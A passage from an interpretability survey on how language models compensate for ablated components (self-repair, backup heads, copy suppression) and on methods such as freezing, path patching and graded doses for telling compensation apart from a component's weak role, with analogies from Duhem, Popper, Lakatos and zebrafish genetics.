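Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited, compared with the earlier estimate of 30%. The two figures may not conflict, because they audited only three example neurons and their intervention swaps a signal for its opposite, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as a deletion does. They say that the audit does not apply to deletions.

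The law has been tested on one true/false task, measured at a single token, and on the IOI circuit. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and switches on after an ablation.

### Dormant backups

Gong and colleagues describe such a component and prove that it can be impossible to recognize in the intact model. For example, a neuron might output zero as long as head A's signal is above half its usual strength. In the intact model, its activation is zero, and neither slightly changing its input nor ablating it has any effect. The same is true of a neuron that never activates, so only weakening A would distinguish the two.

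The proof shows that perfectly dormant backups are possible, but it doesn't show that language models have them. The backup name movers aren't perfectly dormant, because as a group they already slightly support the correct name in the intact model, and their support grows steadily as the name movers' outputs shrink.

This gradual growth fits the affine law, but not the idea that compensation comes only from heads easing their opposition to the answer. Ahmad and colleagues would still call the backups counterweights, because their contribution falls as the name movers' signal rises. The term therefore covers both heads that hold an answer back and heads that help more when others help less, so a negative slope doesn't rule out that other heads took over.

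### Path cuts and model size

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measures the two kinds of response separately by zero-ablating retrieval heads, which do much the same job on IOI sentences as the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Removing the top ten in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of self-repair. Copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing less, other heads and MLP layers added 0.51, and normalization supplied the rest. With twenty or more retrieval heads removed, the response of the other heads and MLP layers was at least twice as large as the reduction in suppression.

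To test what each group of heads responds to, the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads in the Pythia models and left it in place for everything else. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as expected if that output affects them directly. The backup heads, which had contributed more after the full ablation, hardly changed or contributed slightly less. Their compensation seems to depend on some wider change in the network.

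A fixed, direct coupling to the ablated heads would therefore explain how the copy-suppression heads respond, but not how the backups do. The backups could still have a fixed coupling through intermediate components, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open which route the response takes. In GPT-2 Small, however, McDougall and colleagues found a direct link in the weights between the name movers' outputs and where the backups attend, so the route may vary between models.

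The balance between the two responses varies greatly with model size. The table shows the results for six Pythia models when the researchers removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. In the last two columns, they also froze some of the later heads at their outputs from the intact run. All figures are in logits, and a negative loss means the margin grew.

| Model size | Contribution removed | Suppression released | Extra from other heads | Loss | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppressors frozen |
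|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, most of the repair came from released suppression. In the 1B model, none of it did, and a single backup head was enough to cover 90% of the positive attention response on the prompts used to select heads. In the three largest models, neither response restored much, and roughly half to two thirds of the removed contribution was lost. The models differed in this way even though they were trained on the same data in the same order, so finding the mechanism in one model doesn't establish it for the next size up, even within one family.

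The small totals in the large models are also misleading. In the 12B model, the other heads' changes added up to only 0.07 logits, but freezing the selected backups increased the loss by 0.30. Some heads may have helped while others hurt, so that their changes mostly cancelled in the sum. The researchers have not tested this.

In the 1B model, one process can compensate for the loss of another. Freezing its backup head increased the loss by only 0.10, but freezing the suppressors as well increased it by 1.04. This is probably because the backup normally restores the prediction that the suppressors act on, so freezing the backup leaves the prediction weak and the suppressors reduce it less. An experiment that froze only the backup could easily have made it look unimportant.

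Larger models may release less suppression because they have less of it to begin with. In the 410M model, copy suppression lowers the normal margin by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* suggests that smaller models overshoot the answer in their middle layers and then correct it. In the four smaller models, the margin between the two names does peak before the last layer, while in the two largest it peaks at the end. But the margin between the correct name and the average of all other tokens peaks at the end in every model. The overshoot may therefore be specific to the choice between the two names.

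### Why training would produce it

Dropout would reward a network for working with parts missing, but compensation also arose in Chinchilla, which was trained without it. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

It is unclear why a model would have protection against damage that it never encounters in use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might sometimes break components as it adjusts the weights, and that networks able to tolerate this "natural dropout" would do better. They present this as conjecture, and no experiment has confirmed it.

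Self-repair may instead be a by-product of mechanisms that are useful for other reasons. Normalization is part of the architecture, so it needs no further explanation. Copy suppression improves predictions in the intact model. Without the direct effect of head 7 in layer 10, GPT-2 Small goes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues speculate that such heads form to reduce overconfidence or to correct earlier heads that copy too readily. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that suppression in four Pythia models broadly rose and fell with the middle-layer overshoot during training, which is consistent with a correction but doesn't establish it. The backup name movers may also be by-products, if training shaped them to move names on ordinary text.

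The cause, whatever it is, seems to act before instruction tuning, because Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in the base versions of their four models.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) provides evidence that networks can also learn to recover from damage they have never seen. Garg and Beck trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Although the training sequences were all intact, one of the models gave the right answer about half the time when 40% of a sequence was corrupted. Garg and Beck describe this as related to, but distinct from, repair after ablation. A network can infer the missing numbers from the rest of a regular sequence, but an ablation may remove information that it has no other way to obtain.

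### Substitutes and released brakes

McGrath and colleagues describe two toy networks that show why the cause of compensation matters. In each, the output is the sum of a component $x$, which normally equals some value $u$, and a later response $f$. In the erasure network, $f$ is always $-x$, so the output is always zero. In the self-repair network, $f$ is zero while $x$ has its normal value and becomes $u$ when an experimenter sets $x$ to zero, so the output is always $u$. Ablating $x$ changes the output of neither network, even though $x$ supplied the whole output of the self-repair network before the ablation and never influenced the output of the erasure network.

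The same ambiguity arises when compensation is partial. Suppose a head directly contributes 2 logits, but ablating it reduces the total by only 0.6. If a later component had been cancelling 1.4 of those logits, then the head's net contribution was 0.6, and its direct effect overstates its importance. If a backup instead supplied 1.4 logits after the ablation, the head had been adding the full 2.

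The difference is even greater for a goal circuit. A component that opposed the circuit's output can stop opposing it, but this does not supply the goal to the rest of the network. If the model still pursues the goal, something else must be carrying it, and the end of the opposition cannot explain where the goal came from. A substitute could supply the goal itself, in which case the ablated circuit may have been the goal's only active carrier in the intact model.

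Experimenters can partly separate the two by measuring the opposition before the ablation. If an ablation removes a signal without reversing it, the loss of opposition can restore no more than the opposition was subtracting. In the 12B Pythia model, the copy-suppression heads were subtracting about 0.2 logits, so any repair beyond that must have had another source.

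## When may a failed ablation be blamed on compensation?

Compensation is common enough that a defender of the localization hypothesis may well be right to blame it for a failed ablation. But the defender could make the same excuse if the circuit had never played any part in the behaviour, and if the excuse is always allowed, no failed ablation can count against the hypothesis. Philosophers of science have argued about such excuses for over a century, mostly with examples from physics and astronomy.

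### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that no experiment in physics tests a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction, a physicist combines the hypothesis with other theories, including theories of how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other theories is wrong, but the result does not show which.

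One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but the physicist Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also relied on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles, so physicists could have changed those assumptions and kept the idea that light consists of projectiles.

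W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) went much further than Duhem. Quine argued that experience tests the whole of science at once, including mathematics and logic, and that a person can hold on to any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, even by pleading hallucination. People often combine the two views as the "Duhem–Quine thesis", although the philosopher Gillies treats them as separate. Duhem's more modest version is enough for ablation tests, since researchers are unlikely to revise logic to defend a claim about a goal circuit.

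In an ablation test of a goal circuit, the group has at least four members:

- $H$: circuit C carries goal G.
- $A_1$: the ablation removes C's signal about G.
- $A_2$: nothing else takes over.
- $A_3$: the behaviour measured expresses G.

Together they imply that the behaviour will stop:

$$(H \land A_1 \land A_2 \land A_3) \rightarrow \text{the behaviour stops}$$

If the behaviour continues, logic allows only the conclusion that at least one of the four is false:

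$$\neg H \lor \neg A_1 \lor \neg A_2 \lor \neg A_3$$

$A_1$ can fail if the replacement output still contains the goal. It can also fail on individual runs. When McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts, the layer's contribution to the logit fell to about zero on average but varied substantially from one replacement to another.

$A_3$ fails if the model can produce the behaviour without having the goal. The maze network that had learned to go to the top-right corner would reach any cheese placed there, whether or not it was pursuing cheese. An experimenter can't avoid $A_3$ by looking only at internals, because a part's role has to be established through its effects on the whole system's behaviour, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They recommend studying edge cases and patterns of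 breakdown instead of only measuring success at a task. For the maze network, this could mean placing the cheese far from the corner.

A defender who blames compensation rejects the assumption $A_2$, which is an example of what Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, calls a *ceteris paribus* clause, a claim that no other relevant cause is at work. Such claims are hard to establish because there is always another possible cause to rule out. A network at least has a finite number of components, and an experimenter can record all of them. But backups may work in combination, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small alone form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible groups.

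Duhem also describes an experiment that closely resembles an ablation. A physiologist believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves carry the fibres for movement and the back roots those for sensation. The physiologist cuts a front root, expecting part of the body to lose movement but keep sensation. If that part still twitches, the physiologist must report the twitch, and may attribute it to a secondary cause only if a special experiment has given evidence of that cause. Compensation is such a cause, so a defender who blames it for a failed ablation also needs evidence from a special experiment.

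Duhem thought that physicists could rarely isolate the faulty assumption. He compared them to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. An experimenter working on a neural network is more like the watchmaker and can often check $A_2$ separately.

### One result with three explanations

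Suppose a network's output is 1.0, and zero-ablating component P reduces it to 0.7. The numbers are invented, and the output is the sum of all contributions. At least three explanations fit, depending on what another component, Q, does:

- **Backup:** P contributes 1.0 and Q contributes nothing. When P is ablated, Q's contribution rises to 0.7.
- **Eraser:** P contributes 1.0, Q cancels 0.7 of it, and the rest of the network contributes 0.7. When P is ablated, Q has nothing to cancel and its contribution goes to zero.
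- **Weak part:** P contributes only 0.3 and the rest of the network contributes 0.7. Q does nothing.

The table shows how much the output would change under each explanation, with a frozen Q held at its intact value.

| Intervention | Backup | Eraser | Weak part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate P | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Ablate P with Q frozen | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Ablate Q alone | 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Ablate P and Q | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

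Ablating P can't distinguish the three explanations, but each of the other interventions can identify one of them. Freezing Q makes no difference only if P is a weak part, ablating Q alone raises the output only if Q is an eraser, and ablating both P and Q reduces the output to zero only if Q is a backup. Any two of these interventions are therefore enough to identify the right explanation.

An experimenter could instead compare the effect of ablating both components with the sum of the two separate effects, but this would show only that P and Q interact, not how. With the backup, the joint loss is 1.0 and the separate losses add up to 0.3. With the eraser, the joint loss is 0.3 and the separate changes add up to a gain of 0.4. In both cases, the joint ablation does 0.7 more harm than the separate ablations added together.

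Freezing alone can also exaggerate P's importance. If Q is an eraser, freezing it makes it keep subtracting 0.7 after P's signal is gone, which cancels the contribution of the rest of the network. The output falls to zero, even though the network could produce 0.7 without either component. A defender who claims that Q took over a function from P therefore needs evidence that Q is a backup rather than an eraser.

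In this example, if P were a weak part, the experimenter could already tell from its direct effect, which would be 0.3 instead of 1.0. The direct effect doesn't show this for a goal circuit that works through other components, so the experimenter would have to intervene on Q.

In a real network, Q may be a large group of components, some backups and some erasers, and ablating Q may damage functions unrelated to P. The claim that compensation explains a failed ablation still has consequences that an experiment can check.

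### Ad hoc rescues and testable ones

Karl Popper (1934) argued in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that scientists may add an assumption to save a theory only if it makes the theory easier to refute, by ruling out more than the theory did before. His example of an unacceptable assumption is Fitzgerald and Lorentz's proposal that moving objects contract. They introduced it to explain why Michelson and Morley had not obtained the result that theory predicted, and Popper thought it had no testable consequences of its own.

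"Something in the network compensated" fails Popper's rule. The localization hypothesis alone rules out the behaviour surviving when C is ablated, but adding this excuse makes it fit any result. If the behaviour stops, C carried the goal, and if it continues, something else took over. "Q compensated by 0.7" passes the rule because it would be false if the loss were still only 0.3 with Q frozen.

Popper made an exception for dismissing a single, unrepeatable measurement as a mistake, which he considered harmless. Self-repair doesn't qualify, because the same ablation on the same input will produce it again.

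An excuse for a failed prediction can be legitimate even if someone thinks of it only after the failure. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Leverrier proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it. The philosopher Worrall notes that they introduced this planet specifically to solve the problem, but that it also added content to the theory. Astronomers used the proposal to decide where to look, and they found Neptune.

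Lakatos imagines a less successful version of this story. A planet strays from its predicted path, and a physicist proposes that a second planet is pulling on it. A new telescope finds no second planet, so the physicist proposes that a dust cloud hides it. A satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each proposal is testable and fails, but the physicist never blames Newton's theory.

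A defender of a goal circuit could do the same. If freezing Q changes nothing, the backup might be R, or R and S together, or a component that switches on only when Q is frozen. Lakatos (1968) addresses such cases in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* by judging a series of theories instead of one at a time. The series is progressive if each version predicts more than the last and some of the new predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. By this standard, the failure of a third proposed backup counts against the defender's position, even though a fourth may exist.

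Neither philosopher says how many failures should make someone stop defending a hypothesis. Duhem left the decision to "good sense", which he admitted was vague. The physicist Biot defended the projectile theory of light with one correction after another and gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although he could have kept defending it without contradicting himself.

Researchers can also give up on a localization hypothesis too early. Lakatos discusses Prout's theory, which implied that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5, which seemed to refute the theory. But they had assumed that their purification procedures yielded a pure element, and Prout's theory eventually prevailed. So a failed ablation is no reason to stop looking for a backup. Until someone finds one, though, the localization hypothesis has failed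 the test, and the possibility of a backup is not evidence for it.

Lakatos adds that scientists should not discard a theory until they have a better one. In an ablation test, the obvious rival theory is usually that C plays a weak role or none. If that theory is right, the loss will stay small whatever the experimenter does to the proposed backup.

### What a defender owes

Anyone who blames a failed ablation on compensation should first specify which heads, neurons or layers took over. Preferably, they should identify these components on different inputs from those used in the test, because components picked on the test inputs may just be the ones whose removal happened to do the most harm on those inputs.

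The defender should also predict how much the compensator restores, because removing more of a network usually does more damage, with or without compensation. In the backup example, Q's contribution rises by 0.7 when P is ablated, so blocking that rise should cause a further loss of 0.7. A loss of only 0.1 would leave most of the survival unexplained, and a loss of 3.0 would suggest that the experimenter had broken something else.

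Finally, the defender needs an intervention that blocks the compensation, such as freezing Q or ablating it together with P. Blocking other components of similar size should have much less effect. For a goal circuit, the network should also stop pursuing the goal when the compensation is blocked, but keep its other abilities.

The Pythia experiments on retrieval heads nearly meet these requirements in one model, the 410M, where freezing selected backup and copy-suppression heads revealed nearly all of the missing loss. In the 12B model, the loss with both groups frozen was larger than the removed heads' contribution. Blocked compensation can't explain the excess, so other components must have made the loss worse.

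A large joint loss is not enough to establish compensation. The coding model from Sen Sharma and colleagues did badly only when the researchers cut off a broader set of heads than the original 122. The added heads could have been backups for the 122, or they could have carried the sub-goal from the start. Cutting off only the added heads would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the model then did just as badly, there would be little reason to think the 122 heads had carried the sub-goal alone.

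### A precedent from genetics

Geneticists have faced a similar problem. They often study a gene by disabling it, but sometimes the organism still develops normally. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues investigated one such case in zebrafish, involving *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels, in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015).

Two common ways to disable a gene are mutation, which changes its DNA, and knockdown, which leaves the DNA intact but reduces how much of the gene's product the cells make. Zebrafish with a severe *egfl7* mutation looked normal, apart from brain haemorrhages in fewer than 5%, and grew into fertile adults. But when researchers knocked the gene down with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops cells from making the protein, the embryos developed severe vascular defects.

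The mutants might have been compensating for the missing protein, or the morpholino might have been toxic and caused defects that had nothing to do with *egfl7*. To find out which, Rossi and colleagues injected the morpholino into the offspring of parents that each carried one mutant copy of the gene. A quarter of these offspring should be full mutants, which have almost no Egfl7 protein left to lose. A toxic morpholino should still harm them as much as their siblings.

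Of 32 embryos with vascular defects, only 3 were full mutants, compared with the 8 expected by chance. At half the dose, 1 of 42 embryos with defects was a full mutant, and 8 of the 10 normal-looking embryos the researchers checked were full mutants. The mutants were therefore largely resistant to the morpholino, so toxicity could not explain most of the defects.

To find the compensator, the researchers measured more than 6,000 proteins. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly in level between mutants and normal embryos. Emilin3a shares an important segment with Egfl7. It was more than five times as abundant in the mutants, but its level did not rise significantly in the knockdowns. The activity of two related genes also rose in the mutants but not in the knockdowns.

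Finally, they injected embryos with both the morpholino and RNA for Emilin proteins. This prevented the circulatory defects in a significant proportion of the embryos, as did RNA for normal Egfl7. RNA from the mutant *egfl7* did not.

This is much stronger evidence than simply claiming that something must have compensated, because Rossi and colleagues named Emilins as compensators and showed that they can rescue a knockdown. But the rescue does not show that the mutants would develop defects without Emilins. The researchers say only that Emilins are at least partly responsible, and they expect that other genes are involved.

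Compensation is easier to propose than to demonstrate in genetics too. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, list ten genes for which mutants and knockdowns differ, but give a proposed compensator for only two, including *egfl7*.

The analogy between zebrafish and neural networks doesn't hold for what triggers compensation. In zebrafish, the trigger seems to be the mutation or the faulty RNA it produces, not the loss of the protein's function. This is why a knockdown can remove the protein without triggering compensation. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* (2024), a review of zebrafish research, describes compensation that depends on cells destroying the faulty RNA and that can occur in older fish but not in younger ones.

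A single run of a network has no counterpart to this, because later components respond to the missing signal itself. A gentler ablation doesn't avoid the response, since backups such as those in GPT-2 Small switch on gradually, so the experimenter has to block the compensators directly.

Some genetic compensation is more like self-repair, because the loss of a gene's product itself causes the response. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe mice that lack the gene *Rpl22* but make proteins normally. The product of *Rpl22* usually suppresses a closely related gene, which becomes more active when that product is missing.

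### When the behaviour stops for the wrong reason

An ablation can also make a component look like the location of a goal when it only provides an ability that the behaviour requires. For example, if a component lets a coding model begin a new function, the model needs it for every sub-task, and ablating it would stop the model from pursuing any sub-goal.

The replacement output may also push the network into a state it never enters in normal use. Li and Janson estimate that this spoofing causes most of the damage from zero ablation.

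Geneticists have to guard against the same mistake. In the *egfl7* experiments, 2 and 4 nanograms of the morpholino activated the gene *p53*, a well-known side effect of morpholinos, but 1 nanogram did not. Rossi and colleagues recommend a dose that is too low to activate *p53* and that causes no additional defects in mutants already lacking the target gene, since any such defects must have another cause.

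A similar check for a network is to ablate C on inputs where the hypothesis implies it carries no signal about G. If the model gets worse on those inputs too, the ablation is damaging something besides the goal. This check would catch the component that begins new functions, but it would miss damage to an ability that the model uses only when pursuing G. For example, a maze network that could no longer detect cheese would still do well in mazes without cheese.

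Suppose the experimenter replaces C's output with the output C produces on an input with a different goal. If the model then pursues that other goal competently, general damage is unlikely to explain the change in behavior. But as in the maze, the experimenter may have changed what the network detects rather than what it pursues.

Compensation and collateral damage can occur together and hide each other. In the backup example, ablating P causes a loss of only 0.3 because Q restores 0.7. If the ablation also disrupted an unrelated ability worth 0.7, the total loss would be 1.0, as an experimenter who assumed no compensation would predict. Freezing Q would reveal the problem, because the loss would grow to 1.7, which is more than the 1.0 that P contributed. An experimenter who recorded only whether the behaviour stopped would miss it.

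## How can the rest of the network's response be held still?

The usual way to block compensation is freezing, which takes three runs on the same input:

1. Run the intact network and save every component's output.
2. Ablate C and let everything after it respond.
3. Ablate C again, but overwrite the outputs of the suspected compensators with the values saved in run 1.

If the behaviour is weaker in run 3 than in run 2, it depended on how those components responded to the ablation.

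### Freezing the backup name movers

Gong and colleagues froze heads in this way on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For a set of heads $X$ and the logit margin $m$, they measured

$$L(X) = m(\text{name movers ablated}) - m(\text{name movers ablated},\ X\ \text{frozen})$$

Ablating the name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the eight documented backups reduced it by a further 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across four samples of prompts, so the backups' response had been offsetting part of the ablation's effect.

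It is less clear that the backups were special in this respect. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a random set could easily cause as large a loss as the backups. Two other sets of eight caused far larger losses. The loss was 1.97 for heads whose outputs varied in size along with the name movers' outputs. It was 1.36 for the top heads from GradDrop, a gradient method described below, although none of those heads was a documented backup. Some of these losses may come from frozen heads that continue to suppress the correct name, so a large loss doesn't show that the heads took over the lost function.

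The 0.57 is also only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had grown. Freezing the backups cancels that growth, so the rest of the network probably made up the difference. Any part of the network left unfrozen can compensate for the freeze as well as for the ablation.

### Which components to leave free

Freezing everything after C would prevent any further compensation, but it would leave only C's direct effect, which is probably close to zero for a goal circuit. So the experimenter has to freeze the backups but not the components through which C normally works.

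Suppose C affects the output only by sending a signal to a later head R, which contributes 1.0 because of that signal. If the experimenter freezes R and ablates C, R still contributes 1.0 because its saved output already reflects C's signal, so C looks irrelevant. On the IOI task, freezing the name movers while ablating the S-inhibition heads would likewise make the S-inhibition heads look irrelevant, because they work mainly through the name movers. Freezing a head's whole output therefore doesn't work if the head normally passes on C's signal and also compensates for its loss.

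Freezing also puts the network in an unusual state. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can produce a set of activations that no input would produce, and that a model may respond to it erratically. This warning applies at least as strongly to freezing, because in a frozen run some later components behave as if C were present while others respond to its absence. After an ablation, later components respond to the same altered stream. If the goal-directed behaviour stops, the experimenter still has to check that the model's other abilities survived.

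Holding the response still is harder during text generation, because the saved outputs were computed on one particular text. Once the ablated model writes a different token from the intact one, the saved run has no matching values for later tokens. The experimenter would have to run the intact model on the new text at every step to get them.

### Freezing the normalization

The normalizing divisor can still change when every later head and MLP layer is frozen. To isolate its effect, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze all later components in two runs, one with the divisor free to change and one with it fixed at its value from the unablated run. The difference between the two logits is the repair due to normalization alone.

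Each attention and MLP layer also normalizes the stream before reading it. Gong and colleagues recorded the divisors for all of these layers in GPT-2 Small and reused them in the ablated runs. As a check, they first reused the divisors in a run with nothing ablated, which reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

Ablating a backup did more damage once the name movers were gone. Fixing the divisors reduced this increase to 81% of its original size, so normalization accounts for only about a fifth of it. For the other, unrelated heads, the average increase went from about zero to slightly negative, so normalization had been making them look a little more important after the ablation than they were.

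### Path patching and direct effects

Path patching changes what one component sends to another without changing what the first sends elsewhere. To find out how head A affects a later head B, an experimenter replaces A's output, freezes the other heads, and records what B computes from the altered input. The experimenter then reruns the intact network, overwriting only B with the recorded value. Any change in the network's output must come from A's effect on B, and other components cannot make up for A's loss because they still receive A's normal output.

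Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI circuit back from the output, and Rushing and Nanda recommend it as one way to keep a model closer to its normal state. But the experimenter has to choose which paths to test. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth. For a goal circuit early in a large model, testing them all is impractical.

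The direct effect is the easiest path to measure because a single run gives it for every component. However, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that direct effects miss any component that works only through others. At every token position except the last, the direct effect on the next token is zero by definition. A model that represents its goal at the tokens of an earlier instruction would therefore show no direct effect there, even if its behaviour depended heavily on that representation.

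Measurements of direct effects are also less reliable for early layers. Ahmad and colleagues say that these measurements degrade with distance from the output, and that this explains why every compensator found in earlier studies was in a late layer. Self-repair may appear concentrated near the output partly because that is where researchers could measure it.

### Gradients that allow for cancellation

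Replacing components one at a time requires a separate run for each. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. If $a$ is a component's normal output, $\tilde{a}$ its replacement and $Y$ the measured output, the estimated effect is

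$$\hat{I} = (\tilde{a} - a)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

This needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients from the output back to the input.

Self-repair can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose removing a component causes a direct loss of 1.00, but later components restore 0.90, so the true loss is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the restored part by 10%, it gives 0.99, and the estimated loss is 0.01, a tenth of the true loss.

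Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer to zero, which has the same effect as freezing that layer. It then averages the sizes of the estimates:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{I}_\ell\right|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because a component's estimate is zero when GradDrop drops its own layer. Suppose the model in the invented example has twelve layers and one of them does all the restoring. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The average is 1.10 / 11 = 0.10, so the component is no longer easy to miss.

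The researchers tested this on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asked for the country Barcelona is in. Among the neurons whose effects ordinary attribution patching had most underestimated, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio for neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The direct and indirect effects of those two neurons must have largely cancelled. A third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its low score too, it must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

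GradDrop is meant to list candidate components, which the researchers then check by ordinary patching. That check lets the rest of the network respond, so a component could make the list and then fail the check because the network compensates almost completely for its removal. To avoid this, an experimenter would have to freeze the compensating components while checking each candidate.

### Compensation inside an attention head

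Edin and colleagues identified a form of self-repair within a single attention head. The head scores the earlier tokens, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If the experimenter suppresses one token's score, that token's weight goes to the others. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose contents are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Suppressing either of the first two scores moves all the weight to the other of those two tokens, and the output is still 1. Suppressing both moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

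This could easily happen in a goal test. If a prompt stated the model's task twice, a head might read both statements, and blocking its attention to one would change little.

Gradients have the same problem. Let $s_j$ be the weight on token $j$, $a_j$ its score before softmax, and $g_j$ the rate at which the output logit $z$ changes with that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

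If all the tokens with substantial attention weight affect the output equally, the differences $g_j-g_k$ are zero for those tokens and the gradient nearly vanishes, even though the head depends on them as a group. Edin and colleagues recompute the weights during the backward pass with a higher softmax temperature, which spreads the weight more evenly. Tokens with different contents then count for more, and the gradient no longer vanishes. They also hold the normalizing divisor fixed and correct for double counting where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

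Attention self-repair occurred in every input examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. On a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, the combined method averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well the circuits it finds reproduce the model's performance, compared with 1.56 for the best alternative tested on every task. On a second measure, the two were about equal. The temperature adjustment may have contributed little. In a related test of which input tokens matter, leaving it out usually changed the scores only slightly, while leaving out the fixed divisor often lowered them a lot.

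The method estimates what would happen if all the interacting scores changed together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this is the right quantity only if the intervention would change them together, and that they simply assumed it would.

### Choosing a replacement and a dose

Some of the network's response comes from the output used to replace the ablated component's own, so an experimenter can reduce the response by choosing a better replacement. In Rushing and Nanda's measurements on Pythia-160M, zero ablation shrank the normalizing divisor on 100% of the selected tokens, compared with 98.75% for mean ablation and 90.66% for resample ablation. They therefore advise experimenters to avoid zero ablation or to freeze the normalization.

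Although resample ablation does best by these shares, mean ablation did the least unnecessary damage to the median component in Li and Janson's comparison on GPT-2 Small. Zero ablation did worst on both measures.

Zero ablation can even strengthen the signal it is supposed to remove. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, +1 is the normal signal and −1 the opposite one. If a neuron's activation averages $m$ over a true statement and its false partner, and changes by $\Delta$ from the current statement to its partner, then setting the activation to $v$ gives a dose of

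$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A neuron might have an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that $m=2$. On the true statement, $\Delta=-2$, and zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which is twice the signal for "false". On the false statement, $\Delta=2$, and the dose is +2, which is twice the normal signal. Lower activation in this neuron signals "false", so setting the activation to zero strengthens that signal in both cases.

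Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but not for every pair. If a neuron's activation averages 2.2 over the dataset but is 2.1 on one statement and 1.9 on its partner, the dose on the first statement is +2. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which input the replacement activation comes from.

Experimenters can avoid this by setting the dose themselves, and they learn more from several doses than from one. Suppose a later component contributes nothing in the intact model and 1.0 when C's signal is gone. At half dose, it would contribute 0 if it responds only to larger losses and 0.5 if it responds in proportion, but a full deletion gives 1.0 in both cases. Using several doses also shows whether the response to a full deletion continues a trend seen under milder interventions, which keep the network closer to its normal state.

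Gong and colleagues' experiment on gradually turning down the name movers is a good example. The IOI margin fell as follows:

| Share of name movers' output removed | Margin | Loss in this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.061 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.041 |

Each step removes about 0.63 from the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52, but even after the first step the net loss is only 0.08. The network was therefore compensating for most of the loss from the start. A single deletion would have shown only the total loss, which is equally consistent with compensation that begins late and then overshoots.

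Graded doses have so far worked on narrow tasks with two clear answers. For a goal test, the experimenter would need pairs of inputs that differ only in the model's goal. It also isn't obvious that the rest of the network would respond coherently to a state halfway between two goals.

### Why patching does not give a single contribution

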